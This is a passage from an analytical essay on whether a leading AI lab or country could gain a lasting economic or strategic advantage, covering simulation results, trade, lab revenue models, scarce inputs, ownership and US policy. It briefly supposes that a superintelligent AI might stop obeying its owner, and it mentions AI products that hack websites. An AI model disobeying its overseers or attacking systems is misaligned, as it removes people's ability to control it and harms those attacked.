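| Capital moves slowly | The same test applies, but income gaps open later | The conditions look more complicated but reduce to the same test |

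Slow capital therefore only delays the outcome, but scarce hardware can reverse it, as the next table shows for Sytsma's cases. The percentages are the yearly change in the logarithmic gap once the gap follows its long-run trend.

| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 > 0.005, fades 18% a year | 0.06 > 0.0005, fades 22% a year |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 < 0.08, grows 13% a year | 0.015 > 0.01, fades 2% a year |
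| Development flywheel | 0.04 < 0.81, grows 70% a year | 0.02 < 0.09, grows 15% a year |
| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 < 0.01, grows 14% a year | Hardware keeps pace with deployment |

Sytsma uses the "stable gap" to show a lead that persists without continuing to grow. The lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful. Because hardware is scarce, it shrinks instead, but so slowly that it takes about 32 years to halve and therefore looks stable over the 20 years he simulates.

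The leader reinvests its income in hardware, which brings in more income and makes it harder for rivals to catch up. But in each of these cases where the shortage applies, it slows the leader, which also protects the follower.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time and drawing each uncertain parameter at random from its range. He used a hundredfold gap in income per person as his benchmark for an extreme outcome. The leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a gap that wide in 20 years. If the leader then spent 10% of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income.

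| Head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast capital | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs. The length of the head start didn't matter, because φ, ξ and ψ don't appear in the test. In this model, a longer head start can make a growing lead larger, but it can't make a fading lead grow. The remaining runs were technically diverging but had not reached a hundredfold gap after 20 years. The leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

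Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁, meaning that a technology lead was self-reinforcing. Another 80 reached the gap by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two did so through the flywheel alone, because a flywheel that runs for long usually leads to a hardware shortage. Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time of about 10 years for runs with a self-reinforcing technology lead, with the fastest taking about three. The other 82 runs took a median of 14.5 years.

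### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" represents measures such as export controls that slow the leader's research and its supply of hardware. Its medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. Its medium version cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λ₂ by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

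| Response at a fivefold income gap | Hundredfold gaps avoided when technology feeds itself | Hundredfold gaps avoided otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial didn't prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if technological progress sped up further progress, and by an average of 6.9 years if it didn't.

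Strong denial does poorly against self-feeding technology largely because of the size Sytsma chose for the policy. It lowers λ₁ by 0.06, but λ₁ can be as high as 0.5, so the policy turns λ₁ negative only when it starts below 0.06. Those values make up 12% of the positive range, close to the 12% of hundredfold gaps that the policy avoided. A policy that cut λ₁ by 0.3 would do far better, but it may not be feasible.

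Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results partly support this in runs where technological progress leads to further progress. In those runs, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts early, and half as often if it starts at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, force matters a great deal. Strong denial that starts at a fivefold gap still works 93% of the time, three times as often as weak denial, although these figures come from only about 80 runs.

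### Why half the runs is not a 50% chance

Just over half of the runs reached a hundredfold gap. That share would be the probability of such a gap only if the parameter ranges were right, every value within them were equally likely, and the parameters were independent. Sytsma doesn't claim this and calls his results patterns rather than forecasts.

The range for λ₁ matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive, and a positive λ₁ always fails the test. This range therefore made most of the divergence certain before the simulation began. About 78% of runs with a positive λ₁ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If λ₁ had only a 10% chance of being positive, the same runs would give a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time.

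Sytsma found that his results barely changed when he used a fiftyfold threshold, widened the range for δ or lowered α to 0.1. None of these checks tests the range for λ₁.

He based its upper end on estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress. Software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumed that automation makes this growth four times as fast for the leader alone, adding three times the original rate. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the gain remains unavailable to the follower. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53.

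Apart from the problem with the guesses, the calculation does not match the model. It gives a fixed amount by which the leader pulls ahead each year, but in the model λ₁ multiplies the existing lead. With λ₁ at 0.5, a technology gap of 0.1 grows by 0.05 in the next year, while a gap of 4.6 grows by 2.3. So the model makes an intelligence explosion start too slowly and end too fast, at least compared with the estimate it uses.

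### Other assumptions that shape the result

Because λ₁ and the other parameters never change, a lead that starts to grow in the model keeps growing without limit. The gap is measured in logarithms, so each time it doubles, the ratio between the two sides is squared. A leader that is 1.5 times as rich becomes 2.25 times as rich, then about 5, 26 and 657 times. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the lead could settle at a very large but finite size. Constant parameters also rule out the pattern from the earlier month-by-month example, in which Lab A's advantage grew and then shrank again. To reproduce that pattern, λ₁ would have to turn positive and then negative.

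Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people perfectly in every task. Suppose there are nine AI workers for each person, all equally productive. With perfect substitution, having ten times as many AI workers multiplies effective labour by about nine. Sytsma considers weaker substitution in an appendix and finds that a leader can still pull away, because deployment regains its full effect once AI does most of the work. But this holds only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. If it is 0.5, so that some human work is hard to replace, ten times as many AI workers add only 10% to effective labour, and a lead in deployment gives little advantage.

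The model also leaves out trade. The follower can't buy the leader's AI, sell machinery to the leader or team up with a third country. Sytsma acknowledges this and points out that selling AI-made goods to the follower could make both sides richer. Trade could also reduce the follower's incentive to develop its own AI, so it isn't obvious which way leaving trade out biases the result.

### Davidson on outgrowing the world

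In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson makes a related argument in which trade is central. He asks whether the leading country in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone.

Today two economies that both grow 3% a year keep the same relative size. Davidson expects that to change once AI and robots can do all work, because output can then pay for more workers, who produce more output. He illustrates this with an economy whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If output starts at *Y*₀ and *m* sets the pace, output after *t* years is

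*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *mY*₀*t*).

If two economies follow the same accelerating growth path, the larger one is further along it and stays the same number of years ahead. At 3% growth, a country with 50% more output than its rival is 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's. Davidson's leader can therefore pull away without extending its lead in time, whereas Sytsma's pulls away because its advantages reinforce one another.

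Davidson raises several objections himself. One is that countries that trade grow as a single bloc, so if the United States, with about 25% of world output, went it alone, the other 75% could outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States past half. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70% or China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it close to half. Davidson also counts the United States and its allies as already above half, but his rough figures for them, including the whole European Union, add up to only 50.5%.

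No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers around the world. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a temporary loss. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still produce more than half of what remained. The leader could also loosen its trade ties gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

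Another objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a single country, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. He also doubts that it would deter allies united by an ideology.

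Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, and the leader's companies have a strong incentive to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German companies build robots in Germany. To outgrow the world, the US government would have to block many such sales, making its citizens poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks that would take a determined alliance against authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power.

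Kokotajlo disagrees in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Applying his 2019 argument to copying, he says that people take about as long to dismantle and copy a product however fast its makers are working, so when the makers speed up, the same delay leaves the copiers further behind. Davidson answers that followers would use AI to copy as well, and Kokotajlo accepts that copying would then speed up. They still disagree about how good the followers' AI would be. If a country six months behind has only much weaker systems, Kokotajlo is probably right about that period. But Davidson expects the software explosion to run out of easy improvements, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's and might have years to catch up in building factories and robots.

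Neither model shows that a richer country can dominate a poorer one. In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this, though he thinks a large enough technological lead might eventually defeat nuclear deterrence.

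### From countries to labs

Lab A and Lab B share investors and chip suppliers and can hire each other's staff, so a technology lead should fade faster between them than between rival blocs. Sytsma assumes that a technology lead takes at least 2.3 years to halve, but AI labs have often copied one another's methods in months. In his flywheel with scarce hardware, a technology lead on its own would halve in about three and a half years, but the overall lead grows. If the technology lead halved in less than about nine months, λ₁ would be below −0.9 and, by the same test, the overall lead would fade.

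The hardware equation also needs to change. In the model, the leader pays for hardware out of higher income. Lab B can borrow instead, or buy chips from a supplier that doesn't want to depend on one customer, which weakens the link between income and hardware. But investors could also stop funding Lab B as soon as they saw it losing, which would make the link much stronger than it is between countries. If μ, the strength of this link, exceeded the rate at which hardware leads fade, a hardware lead would grow however quickly Lab B copied Lab A's methods. Sytsma's ranges exclude this possibility, because μ never exceeds 0.1 and hardware leads always fade at a rate of at least 0.1.

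Countries and labs also differ in what counts as income. In the hospital example, each hour sold is worth $49 to a country that contains both the hospital and Lab A, and $4 to Lab A. The country can tax or borrow against the whole gain to build more data centres, but Lab A has only its $4 and whatever investors will lend. Sytsma assumes competitive markets within each bloc, so his model doesn't cover how much of the gain a lab keeps.

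In a Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world. He reasons that it would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. He values that capital at about $400 trillion, which is too much for any company to buy. But a company with $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

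Davidson estimates that such capital would take about a year to double when human-level AI first arrived. At that rate, the company would need its monopoly for almost nine years. After a commenter objected that robots would improve further during a software explosion, he found the scenario more plausible, though he would still bet against it. In the LessWrong discussion, he suggests that the most likely version has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double every month. Six doublings would bring the company to only $16 trillion, so the doublings would have to speed up a great deal along the way.

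Existing companies could also hold out for a share. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could refuse a bad offer from the leading lab, wait six months and deal with the next one. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent system would find a way around this, perhaps by buying ASML or hiring away its staff and suppliers. Davidson expects that replacing ASML would take the lab many months.

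If Lab A started its three-month lead with $100 billion of robots and factories, its capital would have to double about once a week to pass $400 trillion before Lab B arrived.

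## Tracing how a lone leader would earn, and who else would be paid

If Lab A's lead lasts and no rival has anything close to its system for several years, the lab has more time to recover its $100 billion. About 570,000 copies could work the 25 billion hours in five years, whereas finishing in three months would take more than 11 million. The lab can also choose whether to make money by selling access to everyone, selling it to a few customers, or keeping the system and running its own businesses.

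### Selling to everyone or to a few

The leading labs mostly sell to anyone who will pay. Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that customers who paid by usage brought in $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025.

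Selling widely leaves most of the work of applying the AI to customers, who find uses that the lab would never have thought of and already have the hospitals, factories and sales staff. But Lab A gets only $4 of the $49 that an hour of AI work creates in the hospital example, and its rivals can train their own models on the output. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens an hour. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes 4 billion tokens. At $5 an hour, Lab B, or a customer acting for it, could buy that many from Lab A for about $111,000. Distilling a superintelligent system would presumably take more tokens, but even a thousand times as many would cost only about a thousandth of what Lab B has already spent on development.

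Selling to only a few customers makes sense when they pay to know more than others do. Information Age's *What if AI is not the new oil?* compares AI to news, which most people read for free, while Bloomberg charges its users, many of them traders, $30,000 a year each. In an invented example, a forecast is worth $100 million to the only fund that has it, but $30 million each to two funds that race to trade on it, so Lab A earns more by selling to one. Armies would also pay more for information their rivals don't have.

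If Lab A has few customers, it can monitor who uses its system and for what, which makes distillation harder. But large customers can bargain. Even Anthropic, which sells widely, got about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from five customers.

### Keeping the system in-house

In *The Last Company*, the anonymous blogger catboosted expects that the winning lab will never release its best model. The lab would open its own hospitals, laboratories and bank, and hide its connection to them for as long as possible. If Lab A owned the hospital, it would keep the whole $49 from each hour of work and could recover its $100 billion after about 2 billion hours.

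The hospital is the difficult part because if its owners know how much AI will add to its profits, they will ask for most of that gain in the sale price. Lab A gets a bargain only if it buys before they find out, or if it can threaten to supply AI only to their competitors. It could build a hospital instead, but would need licences, nurses and patients willing to come. Claude has run a vending machine and a shop without great commercial success, which catboosted blames on the model's limited intelligence. That may be right about a shop, but greater intelligence alone wouldn't get Lab A the licences it needs for a hospital.

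Trading needs fewer buildings. But its profits come from the people on the other side of each trade, who would become wary of a firm that always won. Research is easier to keep private. Ekonom's *AI dá všem luxus minulosti*, a Czech opinion piece, gives the example of OpenAI, which in October published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 tasks, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing. The manuscripts contain far too little text to distil the model from, but they showed rivals what was possible. A lab that patents an invention also has to publish how it works.

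catboosted considers staff the biggest risk to secrecy, because rivals can hire them. Distillation is a smaller risk for a lab that sells nothing. But such a lab also gives up the income that most labs use to pay for chips, so it has to persuade investors to wait, probably without telling many of them why.

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe a strategy between selling access and replacing the customer. They expect price competition between similar models to push labs to seek lasting profits from finished products, systems built into customers' operations, and high switching costs. Lab A doesn't need to lock in its customers while nobody else has a comparable system, but doing so would protect its income if Lab B caught up. It could also sell an older model widely and keep the newest for its own research, as labs already do for weeks or months.

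### Why an abundant input can earn little

Even a lone seller can flood its own market. Suppose that producing anything takes cognitive work, *W*, and a scarce physical input, *M*, such as operating theatres. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes it hard to replace one with the other, output is

*Y* = 2 / (1/*W* + 1/*M*).

At competitive prices, a unit of cognitive work earns what one more unit would add to output, which is 2*M*²/(*W* + *M*)². In the table, *M* is fixed at one unit.

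| Units of cognitive work | Output | Cognitive work earns | Physical input earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.165 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.96 |

Ten times as much cognitive work raises output by 82%, but total earnings from that work fall to a third of what they were. For example, once every operating theatre has nearly all the planning it can use, more planning is worth little, and hospitals compete for theatres instead.

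If Lab A is the only seller and has no running costs, it earns most by supplying one unit, even if it could supply ten. It gains 0.335 by holding back, while the economy loses 0.82 of output. The owners of the physical input lose the most, earning 0.5 instead of 1.65, so they have a strong motive to help pay for Lab B.

The example assumes that people supply no cognitive work. If they supply one unit, Lab A does best by adding two more, and earns only 0.25. The example also assumes that Lab A charges the same price for every unit. If it could charge each customer a fixed fee for unlimited use, it would have no reason to limit supply, because a customer would pay more for ten units than for one.

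If the lab bought the operating theatres, it would also use all ten units, and it would keep the whole 1.82. Before the purchase, the lab and the theatres' owners earned a total of 1, so the purchase would give them another 0.82 to bargain over. This is a better argument for catboosted's point about hospitals than the one the blogger gives.

The result reverses when the inputs are easy substitutes. With an elasticity of 2, ten units of cognitive work raise output to 4.33, 3.29 of which is paid for that work. At that elasticity, a lone seller always earns more by selling more. In general, a seller without running costs gains by cutting supply only if the other input's share of income exceeds the elasticity of substitution. A share can't exceed 1, so this never happens with an elasticity of 1 or more.

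Which case applies probably depends on how long people have to adjust. A hospital can't replace its scanners with better thinking this month, but in ten years a clever design might let it use half as many. Lab A's incentive to hold back would then weaken over time.

### Who holds the scarce inputs

Most AI revenue already goes to owners of scarce resources. Anthropic spent 57 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google take a fee of about 16 cents on each dollar of Anthropic's sales through their cloud platforms, by Reuters' calculation from the 2025 figures in Business Standard.

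Cloud companies also depend on scarce inputs. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) lists grid connections, gas turbines, electrical transformers, water, and gallium, a metal of which China refines about 99%. It argues that if a company can produce at almost no cost, the lasting profit may go to whoever owns the input the company still lacks.

The table extends the list to things Lab A would need outside the data centre and gives one way each might become less scarce.

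| Scarce input | Who holds it | What would make it less scarce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Nvidia, Google, chip factories and their suppliers | New factories, or software that needs fewer chips |
| Data centres and power | Cloud companies, utilities, turbine makers | More power stations and grid connections |
| Land and minerals | Landowners, mining companies, governments | Substitutes for some minerals, but hardly for land |
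| Robots and factories | Manufacturers | Robots that build robots |
| Regulated access | Licensed hospitals, banks and drug companies | A change in the law |
| Customers' data and trust | Existing businesses and professionals | A good record over several years |

Lab A could design a better turbine in an afternoon but still wait years for someone to build enough of them. It has the least influence over licences and trust, because neither intelligence nor money entitles it to them.

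### Whether these inputs would stay scarce

Manidis and Roberts (2026) expect most of the wealth to end up with the owners of "Commanding Heights", which they define as scarce, controllable positions whose holders keep capturing gains as AI improves and spreads. The term, which is also the title of their paper, *The Commanding Heights*, comes from Lenin, who in 1922 defended private trade on the grounds that the state still held the vital branches of the economy. A Commanding Height differs from a temporary bottleneck because more activity strengthens it. The physical input in the table of earnings is an example, since it earns more whenever cognitive work becomes more plentiful.

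They argue from history that inventors seldom get the fortune their inventions create. Gutenberg went insolvent, and the men who grew rich from railways had never built a locomotive. They include the channels through which people abroad would hold digital dollars among the new Heights.

But Manidis and Roberts assume that frontier models become commodities within months. If Lab A's lead lasts, its system is scarce and controllable, so the system itself may be a Commanding Height by their definition. They also show how hard it is to predict which positions will last. They write that Warren Buffett bought newspapers until 2012 and sold them all in 2020 for less than half of what he had paid.

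The opposing view is that superintelligence would soon make whatever it lacked. The world now has millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, and Shulman argues in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that AI could supply the equivalent of billions or trillions. He would be surprised if so large a change left the rest of the economy unchanged.

If Lab A's system also expanded the physical input tenfold, output in the example would rise to 10 and cognitive work would earn 5. If the physical input doubled every year, the tenfold expansion would take about 3.3 years. Lab A would get half of the output if others owned the new factories, and all of it if Lab A owned them. Shulman's argument is convincing over decades but less so for the first few years, because even a trillion researchers would have to wait for concrete to set and for patients to finish drug trials.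 During those years, the owners of existing chips, sites and power stations are in a strong position.

Even if machines eventually make all physical goods cheaply too, people will still be scarce. The economists Alex Imas, a University of Chicago professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, discussed this with Patel in June 2026. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects growth in a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. He includes ordinary jobs, such as a doctor's. An AI might do the paperwork and make the diagnosis, while patients pay extra to hear it from a person.

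In one of Imas's experiments, people spent real money on art prints, and they valued a unique print more if a person had made it than if AI had. When Imas's team told buyers that 500 copies existed, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, but the price of the AI-made one did not change. So people pay for a connection with the artist, and mass production weakens it. The experiment tested only art, so it can't establish how much people would pay for a human accountant.

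Trammell thinks machines will keep producing new goods that people want. A Mongolian in 1400 who foresaw automation might have expected people to get enough yurts, yogurt and horses and spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead spent it on new goods, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. If Trammell is right, most spending could go to the owners of machines, including Lab A. If Imas's relational sector grows instead, much of the money goes to people whom Lab A doesn't employ. Imas stresses that nobody has the consumer demand data needed to settle this.

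The history of computing offers mixed evidence on whether abundance makes computing less valuable. Trammell restates Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, as a halving in the value of computation every 18 months, because people run out of valuable uses as fast as chips improve. Patel replies that an H100 chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago. Better models let old chips do more valuable work, so abundance has not yet made computing unprofitable.

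Imas also contrasts electricity with social media. Both are used everywhere, but electricity's users got most of its benefits, while social media platforms kept much of theirs. His example of an electricity company, New York's ConEd, is a monopoly. A single supplier can evidently leave most of the gains to its customers, although the state regulates ConEd's prices.

### Who owns the winner

Any profit Lab A keeps belongs to its owners, and a single winning lab can have many. Anthropic's listing shows how ownership might be divided. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives the two largest outside stakes, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the founders'. The stakes are valued at the offer price of $83 a share.

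| Owner | Share of the company | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.7% | About $159 billion |
| Google | 13.7% | About $149 billion |
| Dario Amodei and six co-founders | About 10% | Nearly $150 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 7.5% | $81 billion |

The founders' percentage is evidently based on a total that includes staff options. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts that total at $1.5 trillion, compared with about $1.1 trillion for the shares already issued, so staff options and similar claims could be worth up to about $400 billion.

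If Anthropic turned out to be Lab A, Google could still collect a large share of the gains as a shareholder, even if its own models fell behind. Chip makers have a similar hedge, since AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale. Governments can own shares too. Singapore's state investment fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion, according to Bloomberg figures in Asianet Newsable.

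Ordinary lenders gain much less. A $10 billion loan at 5.75% pays $575 million a year, whether Lab A earns $10 billion or $10 trillion. Amodei has said Anthropic would like to borrow this way at some point. Holders of convertible notes can share in the lab's success. Amazon, for example, would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.8% if it converted all its notes.

Governments would collect a share of the winner's profit through existing taxes. Suppose Lab A had Anthropic's shareholders and made $1 trillion of taxable profit in a year. At the US federal rate of 21%, the government would collect $210 billion. If the lab then paid out the rest, Amazon would receive about $116 billion and Google about $108 billion. Shareholders might also owe tax on their dividends. The lab's tax bill could be much smaller while it was spending its income on new equipment, because it could deduct that spending.

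Trammell concludes that a leader can be safely ahead of its rivals without making a few people fantastically rich, provided it is a public company with many shareholders. Anthropic only partly meets that condition. According to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, it set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. That is at most 1.5% of the company. Many more people own a little of it through shares in Amazon and Google, but people without savings own none. Trammell suggests that a government could use a broad tax to buy shares in the labs and give them to everyone. It would have to guess which companies to invest in, or buy some shares in each.

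Owning shares is also different from controlling the company. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and the founders keep control through a separate class of shares. Whoever controls a lab can spend its profits on more data centres and pay no dividends for years. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg could make Meta pay out far more of its profit but prefers to build. Shareholders who want money sooner have to sell their shares, at a price that depends on whether buyers trust Lab A's controllers to pay out eventually.

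## Asking whether governments, rivals or the AI itself would let one lab keep the gains

Lab A could keep its lead, buy every scarce input it needs and still lose the gains. Its own government could seize or tax them, a rival state could wreck its data centres, or the AI could stop obeying it. People who expect a sole winner often reply that superintelligence would make its owner powerful enough to stop anyone from interfering.

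### Superintelligence as a source of force

A leader might outgrow everyone else without using force, but Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as the power to impose one's will on others. The blogger Pimpale gives a more testable definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. An actor has this advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and if it is plausibly willing to do so. Willingness matters because a weapon that its owner would never use would not stop rivals.

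In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that superintelligence would bring such power. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

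At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, but Lab A's three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. To match the coalition's advantage in three months, military technology would have to advance 80 to 120 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the first superintelligent systems might be dangerous before anyone had deployed them widely.

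Before a design can help defeat an army, somebody has to obtain materials, build equipment in quantity, test it, and train an organisation to use it. Against a nuclear power, the attacker must also escape retaliation. Pimpale explains that deterrence fails only if the victim's leaders cannot or will not strike back, if their weapons don't survive the attack, or if the retaliation does no harm that the attacker cares about. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could prevent this and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them.

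Nobody can settle this by experiment. In a strategy paper for the US government, RAND treats it as one of five main uncertainties, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026).

A decisive advantage is much more plausible for a state that controls Lab A than for Lab A itself, unless software alone is enough. Lab A's chips, power lines and staff are all in places where a government has police and soldiers. Pimpale notes that usually only states can hold the kind of weapon that works as an open threat. A company would have to keep its weapon secret until it used it, and it could hardly hide the factories needed for a large force.

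### What a state could take from a private winner

Seizure is the most direct option. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over AGI development to some extent, as it did with the atomic bomb, though Pimpale wrote that the government had shown no plans to do so. A government can seize a company quickly, but the courts can undo it. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. Lab A's shareholders could therefore lose the company and still be rich, depending on whether a court valued it before or after the breakthrough.

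A government that doesn't want to own the lab can control what the lab needs. It can restrict chip sales, refuse grid connections or bar its own agencies and contractors from buying the lab's products, as the United States did when it blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. These measures work best against a lab that still needs more hardware.

Antitrust law is slower and narrower. In the United States, a company may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won with a better product. It breaks the law only if it gains or protects the monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals. A case can also take much longer than Lab A's three-month lead. The government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024.

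A tax could give the public most of the gains while leaving Lab A in charge and the only lab making money. The government would now collect $210 billion from a profit of $1 trillion. If Congress set a rate of 80% on profits above, say, $100 billion, it would collect $741 billion.

The government could also set conditions on release, such as safety tests or a duty to supply competitors' customers on equal terms. But a rule that covers only release does not restrict a lab that keeps its best model for its own research and businesses.

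A government might not want to use any of these powers. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. A government with that view might protect Lab A from its rivals.

### What the United States has done so far

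Almost everything the federal government has asked of the leading labs is voluntary. The table lists the main steps in 2026.

| Date | Step | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Order setting up government checks of frontier models before release | Voluntary |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force, to report within 120 days | Advises the president |
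| 16 November | Rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad | Binding |
| 23 November | Export blacklisting of Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies | Binding |
| 3 December | Dates for carrying out the Accord | Voluntary |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the one-page Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its main commitments as layers of controls and audits, including internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, and outside review. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Trump called the commitments "morally binding". At the December meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according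 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern safety, so a lab could meet all of them and still keep everything it earned.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the binding steps, which are export controls. These limit China's access to chips. They don't restrict an American winner and, if anything, remove some of its competitors.

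Ordinary liability law already applies to AI labs. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His group is considering whether to make labs report such incidents.

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, that would each let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This suggests that the voluntary checks constrain labs more than their legal status implies. SAFE would also cover models that a lab uses only internally, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

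A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also pause the training of systems that use more than 10^25 FLOP until a federal review process exists, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 50 times that much compute.

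None of these proposals is law. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ending a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress, so even if all of them voted to override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

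### Whether rival states would allow a winner

A foreign government has more reason to stop Lab A than Lab A's own government does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such a government would threaten sabotage, and that this threat already restrains the leading powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

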